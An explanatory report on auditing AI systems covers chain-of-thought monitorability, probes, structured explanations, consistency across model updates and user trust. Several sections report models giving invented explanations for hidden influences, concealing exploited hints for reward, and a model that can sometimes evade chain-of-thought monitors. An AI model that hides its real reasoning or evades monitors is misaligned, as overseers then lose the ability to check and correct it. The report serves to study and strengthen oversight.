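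Most of the explanations were invented, such as the claim that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. The true admission rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 edited runs, including those in which the model had ignored the order and had nothing to admit. If all of DeepSeek-R1's admissions of the mild reason came from lists that left the item out, the rate among those lists would be about 63 per cent. The rates for the extreme reason would stay low even after this correction. These results give auditors a strong reason to save the chain of thought when the system produces it, because the system may give a different explanation if asked a week later.

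### When a model has to write its working

A model can copy the letter D from a hint without written working, so the hint has little reason to appear in the text. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined whether chains of thought still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, together with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email with a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, followed by a note that the answer to the mathematics problem was four more than the puzzle's solution. A model that then solved the mathematics problem had almost certainly used the clue.

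METR first checked which clues the models could understand without writing anything. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that required written working, and found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is a lower standard than acknowledging the clue. Suppose a model writes that it saw a calculation in a dream, then works through the arithmetic from the clue. It would pass METR's test because the steps are visible, even though it lied about where they came from. When METR required the models to admit using a clue, the models did not do so reliably, even when the clue was hard.

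METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to read the chains of thought and decide whether the first model had used a clue, without showing it the clues. o3 detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did about as well on the easy clues, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when no real solution comes before it.

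Even at those rates, an auditor would have many false alarms to check. If the fund's assistant made 10,000 decisions and used forbidden information in 100 of them, the detector would flag about 99 of those and 376 of the other 9,900, so about four flags in five would be wrong.

METR's results and the hint studies are compatible because they concern different kinds of influence. A model sabotaging a complicated project without being caught would probably have to plan, and the plan would tend to appear in the text, whereas favouring a Harvard graduate takes no planning or arithmetic. Chains of thought are therefore likely to be more useful for investigating elaborate misconduct than for the bias audits that many organisations have to carry out. METR's near-perfect result may not carry over to other models or to ordinary use, because METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the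 clues, and all three models date from 2025.

### How faithfulness changes between versions

Whether a model needs to write out its working depends on the model. A more capable successor may solve the donkey puzzle without writing out the steps, and METR would then have no reason to expect to see them. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several rival AI companies and elsewhere, called the chance to monitor models this way "new and fragile".

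OpenAI measured a decline when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, usually another AI model, can tell from the available evidence what a model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI summarises the results with a score based on two rates:

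$$g^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags everything gets zero, as does one that flags nothing.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to Astra's shorter reasoning. At the same "medium" effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. On three kinds of task, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. Keeping the effort setting the same across versions is normally good practice, but here an auditor who did so would be comparing long chains of thought with short ones.

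Length didn't explain everything, because Astra remained harder to monitor on two other kinds of task even when it wrote more. OpenAI had introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought looked unrelated to the change. On one of these tasks, which involved health questions and a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did. So faithfulness can fall in the chain of thought but rise in the final answer between the same two versions.

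OpenAI also found that Astra can complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that such tasks may now be about ten times as long, measured by the time a person needs to do them. OpenAI's earlier article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called that limitation reassuring, but Astra controls its chain of thought much better and can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to.

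OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, though it has little reason to exaggerate a finding like this. It also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. A model can behave better and still be harder to check, so an auditor needs to measure how well it behaves and how easily it can be checked separately.

Training can also weaken the link between a model's stated reasoning and its behaviour. Rewarding a model only for its final answers gives it little incentive to describe honestly how it found them. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study found that such training made chains of thought slightly more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. In a related experiment, models learned to exploit hints for reward and mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning could be worse, because the model might learn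 to leave out a suspicious step and still act on it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, and is still investigating why the model has gained so much control over that reasoning.

A change in design could remove the written reasoning altogether. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times before producing a token, so the model can do more computation without writing anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies going further, until models reason entirely in numbers that nobody can read. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the new design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

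For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor or investigate. They consider the chain of thought the most informative signal available today, but think it is under significant pressure. Memory is another concern. An auditor can read an assistant's saved notes if they are in ordinary language, but a future system might store its memories as lists of numbers or keep updating its weights.

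The report relies mainly on expert judgement and existing research. The experts disagreed about whether reasoning without words will take over, but the report's practical advice doesn't depend on the answer. Taylor and colleagues want developers to state which properties their safety claims rely on and to measure them in each new model, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". They also recommend keeping the most informative signals out of training, so that these remain an independent check. UK AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended that developers publish monitorability results with their models. Results for each snapshot would be more useful to an auditor than one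 figure at launch.

### Measurements inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can look for influences that the text omits. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one piece of information from them:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the researcher fits to labelled examples. To study the fund's model, a researcher could collect activations from pitches by Harvard graduates and identical pitches by other founders, then fit the probe so that $s$ is high for the first group and low for the second.

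If the probe works at the point where the model chooses an amount, information about the university is still present there, but the model might not be using it. To find out, the researcher can adjust the activations in the direction of $w$ and see whether the offer changes. If it does, and the chain of thought never mentions universities, the researcher has good evidence of an unstated influence. The adjustment could also disturb something else, so the researcher can also check the result by changing the university in the prompt.

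Internal measurements can also show when an influence begins. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied how models evaluate sources, a central task for the border analyst's assistant. The models responded to whether a source sounded methodical but hardly at all to whether its statistics were possible. This weakness was detectable in the activations before the written reasoning started. In the four models tested both with and without written reasoning, the reasoning did not correct it. The analyst might read a careful discussion of a source's reliability without realising that the model had already accepted impossible numbers.

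Hao and colleagues used activations to study the invented explanations in their experiment and found strong activity along directions associated with sycophancy and deception. This suggests a consistent pattern but doesn't establish that the models intended to deceive anyone, because these directions may also respond to related features of the text, such as a defensive tone.

Taylor and colleagues consider internal methods promising but not yet mature enough to replace what might be lost elsewhere. Companies have begun to use simple probes in some products, while the more advanced methods remain experimental. Internal measurements can go out of date too. A new snapshot may represent "elite university" with a different pattern of numbers, so an old probe could detect nothing even though the bias remains. The auditor would have to retest the probe after each update, which would require access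 to the new weights.

### What an auditor can infer from a trace

The auditor first needs the original chain of thought, which many companies do not release. Hao and colleagues left out closed models for this reason. Even specialist evaluators may get only limited access. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, could see Astra's chain of thought for two of three days. It had not been able to see Sol's at all, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

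A trace that mentions a forbidden influence is useful evidence. If the fund's assistant writes "Harvard founder, so increase the offer", the auditor can change the university and check whether the offer changes. This test is necessary because the model may have mentioned the university without relying on it.

The absence of such a sentence may be only weak evidence that the university had no influence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the university affected a particular offer. If the model mentions such influences only 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with Anthropic's hints, a trace with no mention of the university lowers that chance only to about 24 per cent. If a monitor could detect the influence in the text 99 per cent of the time, a trace with no sign of it would lower the chance to less than 1 per cent. (Both figures assume that the auditor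 never finds a sign of influence where there was none.) The auditor therefore needs a detection rate for the same kind of influence in the same snapshot, so a rate measured with hard mathematics clues can't be used for university bias.

Even if the trace is unfaithful, a reviewer can check the stated argument for errors, such as a citation to a document that the border assistant never received. Whether an explanation helps people predict the model's other answers has to be tested separately, on those answers.

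To find out what caused an answer, the auditor has to change the input, the written reasoning or the activations. Facchini, for example, changed the founders' universities. Such tests can show that the university raised the average offer, but often can't show whether it raised a particular founder's offer. For that founder, the written reasoning may be the only record of what the model considered.

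## Whether consistently structured explanations can replace fixed behaviour

If an explanation is sometimes the only record of how a system reached a decision, an organisation might promise good explanations instead of fixed behaviour. The system's answers could change with each update, but each would come with its sources, assumptions, alternatives and a level of confidence. Courts already work a little like this. Two judges may decide similar cases differently, but they publish their reasons, which an appeal court can check.

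The argument for this substitution has four premises:

1. A constant structure lets a reviewer check each answer on its own.
2. The explanation gives grounds that support the answer.
3. Those grounds bind the system in like cases.
4. Someone checks.

The word "constant" could describe an explanation's format, its grounds or the verdict. The format is constant if every explanation has the same parts, the grounds if the system applies the same rule in the same way to every case, and the verdicts if the same case always gets the same answer. A template for explanations guarantees only a constant format, whereas fixed behaviour keeps the verdicts constant, or at least their distribution.

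### Ten pitches and two versions of a model

Suppose the venture capital fund makes its system complete the same form for every start-up, with a decision, a rule, the evidence, the best argument against and a level of confidence. The rule is always "Fund companies whose customers clearly want the product". A partner takes this to mean at least 50 paying customers and uses it to predict the decisions on ten pitches. The fund then runs the pitches through the old version of the model and the new one:

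| Pitch | Paying customers | Founder from elite university | Prediction from the rule | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | Yes | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| B | 140 | Yes | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| C | 95 | No | Fund | Fund | Decline |
| D | 80 | Yes | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| E | 60 | No | Fund | Fund | Decline |
| F | 45 | Yes | Decline | Fund | Fund |
| G | 30 | No | Decline | Decline | Decline |
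| H | 20 | Yes | Decline | Decline | Fund |
| I | 10 | No | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| J | 0 | No | Decline | Decline | Decline |

The rule predicts nine of version 1's decisions but only six of version 2's. All 20 forms are complete and contain the same rule. On pitch C, version 2 writes that 95 customers are too few to show clear demand in a crowded market. On pitch H, it writes that 20 customers show clear demand at such an early stage. A reviewer might accept either form alone, but would see from reading both that the rule no longer means the same thing from one pitch to the next.

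Ten pitches are too few to prove that the update caused this. If the model samples its answers, three decisions might have changed by chance, and three chance changes would all move in the same direction relative to the rule a quarter of the time. If 30 out of 100 decisions changed, all away from the rule, chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

### What a template adds

A template makes individual answers easier to check, even when the model changes. The reviewer knows where to look for the sources and can spot a missing assumption by its empty box, and software can confirm that each cited document exists.

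The benefit depends on what goes into the template. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Software then identified the part of the passage that most influenced each answer and inserted it into a fixed sentence. When the template quoted the most influential sentence, another model became 10 to 17 percentage points better at predicting the first model's answer to a further question about the passage. Quoting only the most influential word or phrase changed prediction by about one point or less in either direction. Asking a language model to express the same kind of evidence more fluently improved prediction by only about 2 points.

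More structure doesn't necessarily help either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. Some learned to write a short paragraph, and others a report that listed each cause, the evidence for it and the explanations that the evidence ruled out. The researchers found no consistent benefit from the longer format, but they tested it as a training target and didn't measure whether it helped human reviewers find mistakes.

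Intelligence agencies have long used a shared structure called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. For the border crossing, the columns might be a planned closure, roadworks and a bluff.

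Controlled trials of this method have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced how much people favoured their initial view, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate and less coherent.

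Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported similar problems in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not, and those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence on bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent. The two later studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors and probably many participants.

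These trials measured the analysts' judgements, while an audit needs a record that someone else can check. A wrong conclusion may be easier to correct when it comes with a complete table than when it is written in flowing prose. But the trials still count against assuming that two analysts, or two versions of a model, will agree because they complete the same form. Mandel and colleagues had more success with arithmetic, cutting the error by 61 per cent when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged across analysts.

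### Good grounds for different answers

A model's explanation can support its answer without playing any part in producing it, and experiments with planted hints show that models often leave out what influenced them. Efforts to improve explanations can make them less accurate about what drives a model's decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their own decisions. One kind of prompt led them to propose smaller edits that agreed better with human reasoning but were less likely to change the models' decisions.

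The usual reply is that someone challenging a decision needs a justification, whatever went on inside the model. But there may also be good reasons for the opposite decision, as in the border analyst's case, where the evidence was mixed.

The same problem appears when engineers train a model, because many different models can fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is at most slightly higher:

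$$R = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks in pools of 100, typically varying one random element of the training at a time, such as the starting weights. They found that networks that gave the same answer to the same input could still rely on different features of that input. With tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in the networks' most important features. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods used to identify important features, which are imperfect.

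Retraining can therefore change the grounds for a verdict without changing the verdict, and the explanations from before and after can both be true of the models they describe. A changed explanation still raises the question of why the organisation uses this model and not an equally accurate one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate model would accept, and calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase it borrows from Black and colleagues. The explanation of the rejection may be correct, but it doesn't cover why the bank chose that model.

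### Whether a reason binds its giver

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits people beyond that decision. If the fund says it rejected a company "because it has no technical co-founder", that reason applies to every company without one, and the next founder has grounds for complaint if the fund backs a rival with the same weakness. Schauer thinks a stronger consideration can override this commitment, but whoever gave the reason must then explain why the cases differ.

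Among people, reasons can partly replace constant verdicts because people can be held to the reasons they gave before. A judge remembers earlier rulings, or has lawyers to quote them, and loses credibility by ignoring them. A language model that assesses a new pitch normally can't see the explanation it wrote for the last one, and it loses nothing by contradicting itself. Auditors therefore need to measure whether its stated reasons predict its later decisions.

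Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed measuring this by counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation of one answer lets people infer the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation's precision is the share of such inferences that match the model's actual answers. A false explanation can therefore be precise, as this one would be if the model did say that penguins can fly.

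In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, inferences from the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right 77 to 84 per cent of the time. This precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation, so a reviewer can't judge it by reading carefully.

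Precision can be high simply because the model is easy to predict. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Suppose the partner could predict six of the ten funding decisions for either version of the model without knowing the rule. Knowing the rule raises this to nine for version 1, a gain of 30 percentage points, but leaves it at six for version 2, even though the rule is worded the same.

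### What the measurements show

The most encouraging large study is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on tasks such as predicting heart disease or whether an employee would resign. Five other models predicted the tested models' answers to 7,000 related cases, with and without the explanations. Each related case differed from an original in one or two details. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the mistakes that the predictors made without them.

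Any sensible explanation would have produced some of the gain. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, most of the benefit remained. The model's own explanation was consistently a little better, which suggests it contained some information about that particular model. Random variation in answers also limits how well anyone can predict them, but it accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models the researchers checked.

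Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Either answer might look principled alone, so an auditor would have to compare the two to see that the stated principle didn't decide them.

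Results vary with the task and who makes the predictions. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to longer answers by checking whether points described as important in an explanation also appeared in later outputs. For GPT-4 Turbo, 81 to 89 per cent of these points reappeared in news summaries and 51 to 59 per cent in medical suggestions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and AI judges predict answers to yes-or-no questions. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted more answers correctly without explanations.

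Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations in a harder setting. They searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake, and had five predictors judge whether a given edit to the prompt would change it. Explanations from two untrained models did not help the predictors. After training, the models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

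The difference from Mayne and colleagues' result probably has much to do with the tasks. A model that classifies patients from a short list of facts may apply something close to a rule, and an explanation can include that rule. A strange mistake in a long conversation may have a cause that nobody would think to mention. The fund's pitches lie between the two, so the fund can't use either study's figure. It would have to measure the gain on its own cases, and again after an update.

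An engineer can also try to make a model keep to the reasons it gives, for example through training. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples with consistent explanations. Consistency improved by a relative 10 per cent on the kinds of question used in training, and by 4.5 per cent on others.

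Giving the model its earlier explanation may work better. As a check on their method, Limpijankit and colleagues did this before asking for a new output, and precision rose to 100 per cent. The fund's application could retrieve the forms for similar pitches and add them to the prompt. However, an explanation that lists points to include is easier to follow than one that contains a vague phrase like "clearly want the product". The stored forms would also become learned state, and a mistake on an early pitch could spread to every similar pitch that came later.

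### Explanations before and after an update

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations, like answers, can vary from run to run even without an update. They can also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models whether two database records described the same thing, and which parts of the records mattered most. It compared the rankings across prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, which means that, without ties, two rankings put about 80 per cent of pairs in the same order.

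An auditor can apply the same idea to successive versions of a model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score based on the average change in feature importance from one version to the next. A score near 1 means that the explanation hardly changes. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes comparing the change in a model's reliance on each feature with the change in its answers. If an update made the fund's model rely less on customer numbers, this comparison could show whether the decisions that changed were those on pitches with many customers.

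Stable explanations aren't always good, though, because an accurate explanation may have to change when the model does. *ReasonX* (2026) illustrates this with two small decision trees trained on different halves of the same income data. For the same person, some of the rules about what would change the first tree's prediction didn't fully hold for the second. Someone who followed the old advice for getting a better result might find that it no longer worked.

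An explanation can also keep its general shape while becoming less accurate. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a system that flags unusual card payments. He tested explanations by replacing the five features they ranked highest with typical values, which should change the system's score if those features matter. Explanations from an earlier model still identified features that mattered to a retrained one, but they were consistently less accurate than new explanations. For the original model, the top five features' share of total importance fell only from 18 to 17 per cent over the test period. Ozechi concludes that a stable structure doesn't guarantee accuracy and that an explanation is specific to the model that produced it. The study covers one dataset and one kind of model, but the fund's ten pitches illustrate the same danger.

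### Changing a policy and explaining the change

Public bodies face a similar problem, because they must be able to change their policies without treating people arbitrarily. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, had tolerated isolated swear words on television, but in 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003.

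In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted the FCC's explanation for changing its policy by five votes to four. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and must have good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency needs a more detailed justification if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

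The case suggests a more modest standard than fixed behaviour. The fund could update its model as long as it acknowledged which decisions had changed and defended the new ones. Version 2 fails that standard because its forms state the old rule without mentioning any change. Adding a box for "changes from earlier decisions" wouldn't be enough, since version 2 has no record of what version 1 decided. Before switching, the fund would have to run both versions on the same past pitches and compare the results.

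A reason for updating a model is also different from a reason for its new verdicts. "Our provider retired the old model" explains why the fund switched, but it doesn't justify rejecting a company with 95 customers. The FCC chose its new policy and could argue for it, whereas the fund and its provider may not know why the new model treats pitch C differently. If the fund can't find a good reason for the different verdict, it can refuse the update for as long as the old version is available, or have a partner overrule the model.

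Even a well-explained change may come too late for some people. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, Fox won because the FCC had not given fair notice of the new policy before the broadcasts. A founder who spent months meeting the fund's published criteria could make a similar complaint, at least morally, if an update changed what the criteria meant the week before her pitch.

### Who does the checking

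Explanations give protection only if someone reads them, and reading a sample is feasible. If 5 per cent of the fund's forms contained a serious error, a reviewer who read 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Checking whether the system applies its reasons consistently takes much more work, because the reviewer has to compare cases, and a thousand pitches make 499,500 possible pairs. Software can select the similar ones, but someone has to decide what counts as similar, and that choice can determine whether the reviewer finds a contradiction.

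Some misleading explanations also seem plausible on careful reading. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it only four times.

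They found this through experiments in which AI agents edit a prompt, collect new answers and measure the difference. A full investigation costs $1 to $2, so the fund could afford to investigate a sample of its decisions. But the experiments require the version of the model that made the decision, so an organisation that relies on explanations instead of fixed behaviour still needs access to each version until someone has checked its explanations.

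### Which audits can rely on explanations

How much an auditor can do with structured explanations depends on the purpose of the audit:

| Aim | Are structured explanations enough? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contest one answer | Often | The cited documents and the facts of the case |
| Justify a change of policy | Partly | Old and new verdicts on the same cases |
| Check that a rule applies to everyone | No | Verdicts on similar cases |
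| Estimate how often the system is wrong | No | Many answers, and the correct ones |
| Find a bias between groups | No | Many verdicts, and each person's group |
| Reproduce an old answer | No | The snapshot, the full input and the settings |

Explanations are most useful for contesting a single answer. If the founder of company C learns that the fund rejected her for having only 95 customers, she can point out that she now has 300. She can do this even if the fund has since replaced the model. A rejection without an explanation would have given her nothing to correct, even if the system never changed. But she couldn't learn from her own form that the fund had accepted a company with 20 customers.

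She could not discover the pattern in version 2's decisions from the forms either. It funded all five founders from elite universities and none of the others, a split that would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if universities made no difference. None of the ten forms mentions a university, so reading them all would give an auditor no reason to suspect this. Mayne and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. When models predicted people's incomes, the models' explanations were more likely to mislead the predictors about cases that differed in education or occupation, but not about cases that differed in race, sex or age.

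A consistent structure can still make this kind of bias easier to find. If every form records the decision and the amount in the same place, software can extract them from thousands of forms and compare the averages for each group. Auditors have to take the founder's university from the original application, because the model may leave it out of the form.

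## How different answers to the same question affect trust

If a border analyst's AI assistant answers "likely" in July and "roughly even chance" in August to the same question, a minister may stop trusting it. Partners at a venture capital fund may react the same way if their system gives two different recommendations on the same pitch. This loss of trust could make their decisions better or worse, depending on which of the system's answers they stop following.

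### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust here means the belief that a system will give good answers, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the system. Reliance means acting on the system's answers, so researchers count how often people submit the same answer as the system or switch to it. A person can have one without the other. For example, a partner might say that she doesn't trust the assistant but still approve every offer it suggests because she is busy.

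Reliance is calibrated if a person follows the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $a$. If a user follows a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, the user will be right with probability

$$ar + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Lower trust can be better, because it may reduce $w$. But it usually reduces $r$ too, and that matters more if the system is usually right. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time, a warning that stops users accepting one in ten of its right answers must also stop them accepting nine in ten of its wrong ones to break even. If the system is right half the time, stopping them accepting one in ten of its wrong answers would be enough.

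### Experiments with inconsistent answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave a first answer, then read one, two or three passages that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's capacity.

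After adjustment for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right, people who saw conflicting passages rated the AI 0.16 standard deviations lower and did 0.13 standard deviations better on the questions. Before adjustment, the two groups' average scores on the questions were similar.

The effect on reliance was larger. When all the passages gave the same answer and it differed from a person's first answer, 54 of 57 people switched to the AI's answer. These included 18 of the 19 who had started with the right answer and then read only wrong passages. When the three passages conflicted, only 38 of 54 people switched to the majority answer.

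However, the conflict reduced switching about as much when the majority was right (from 95 to 71 per cent) as when it was wrong (from 95 to 69 per cent). The groups were small and answered a single question, but the results show no sign that reliance became better calibrated.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment on the contents of a single response. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's responses included an explanation, some included links to sources, and some had both or neither. The last two columns below apply the formula above to the results, first for a system as accurate as Theta and then for a better one:

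| Theta's response | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | User's accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | User's accuracy if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what calibrated reliance requires. The final column is only an illustration, since people might treat a better system differently. Still, in every row they would have done better if they had always followed the 90 per cent system, because most people get these questions wrong on their own and distrusting the system would rarely have helped them.

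Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself, so their accuracy was 16.7 per cent in the first case and 30.3 per cent in the second.

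Kim and colleagues did not insert these contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't measure how much one would reduce people's reliance on a right answer. If contradictions reduced reliance on right answers as much as on wrong ones, users of a system that was right 90 per cent of the time would be about 11 percentage points less accurate overall.

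A later experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), found a bigger drop in reliance. Participants gave the same answer as the model 85 per cent of the time when its response was consistent and 62 per cent of the time when it was inconsistent. Whether the model was right had no statistically significant effect on how often they followed it. The questions were again outside common knowledge, so an inconsistency was one of the few clues participants had to whether the model was right.

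Stated trust is a poor guide to how much people rely on a model. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that set out the claims in a model's answer alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, a medium-sized effect (0.44 standard deviations). The study found no significant change in how much they relied on it, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest change. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about their experience of false statements from language models, and 49 per cent said their trust had not changed, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. Users were recalling past experiences, and the study doesn't show whether those who lost trust also started checking more answers.

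### When a better model leads to worse decisions

An update can cause a different problem, because it may change which answers deserve trust while the user sees no contradiction at all. Suppose the fund's assistant checks the accounts of 100 start-ups for mistakes, and its record before and after an update is as follows:

| | 60 software companies | 40 restaurants | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
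| New version right | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Over the years, a partner has learned to accept the old version's results for software companies and to check its results for restaurants herself. If she never makes a mistake, she and the assistant get all 100 right. After the update she keeps the same habits, so she accepts ten wrong results for software companies and spends time checking 40 restaurants that no longer need it. Their joint result falls by ten points even though the assistant's own result has improved by ten.

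Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this risk with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

If the new version is still right about the 20 restaurants that the old one got right, it keeps 70 of the old version's 80 right results, so $C$ is 0.875. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The score covers every case, including those the user never trusted. This partner cares about the 60 software companies, and only 50 of those results are still right.

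Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with a game in which online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and sound ones, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Marvin was initially right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, a worker had to notice when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

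Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. When the update was compatible, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, for example, workers earned more. When it introduced errors on other objects, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had not changed. Their results stabilised again once they had learned the new pattern, which they could do because the game revealed the result after every object. The fund's partner may get no such feedback for years, and could keep her outdated habits until then.

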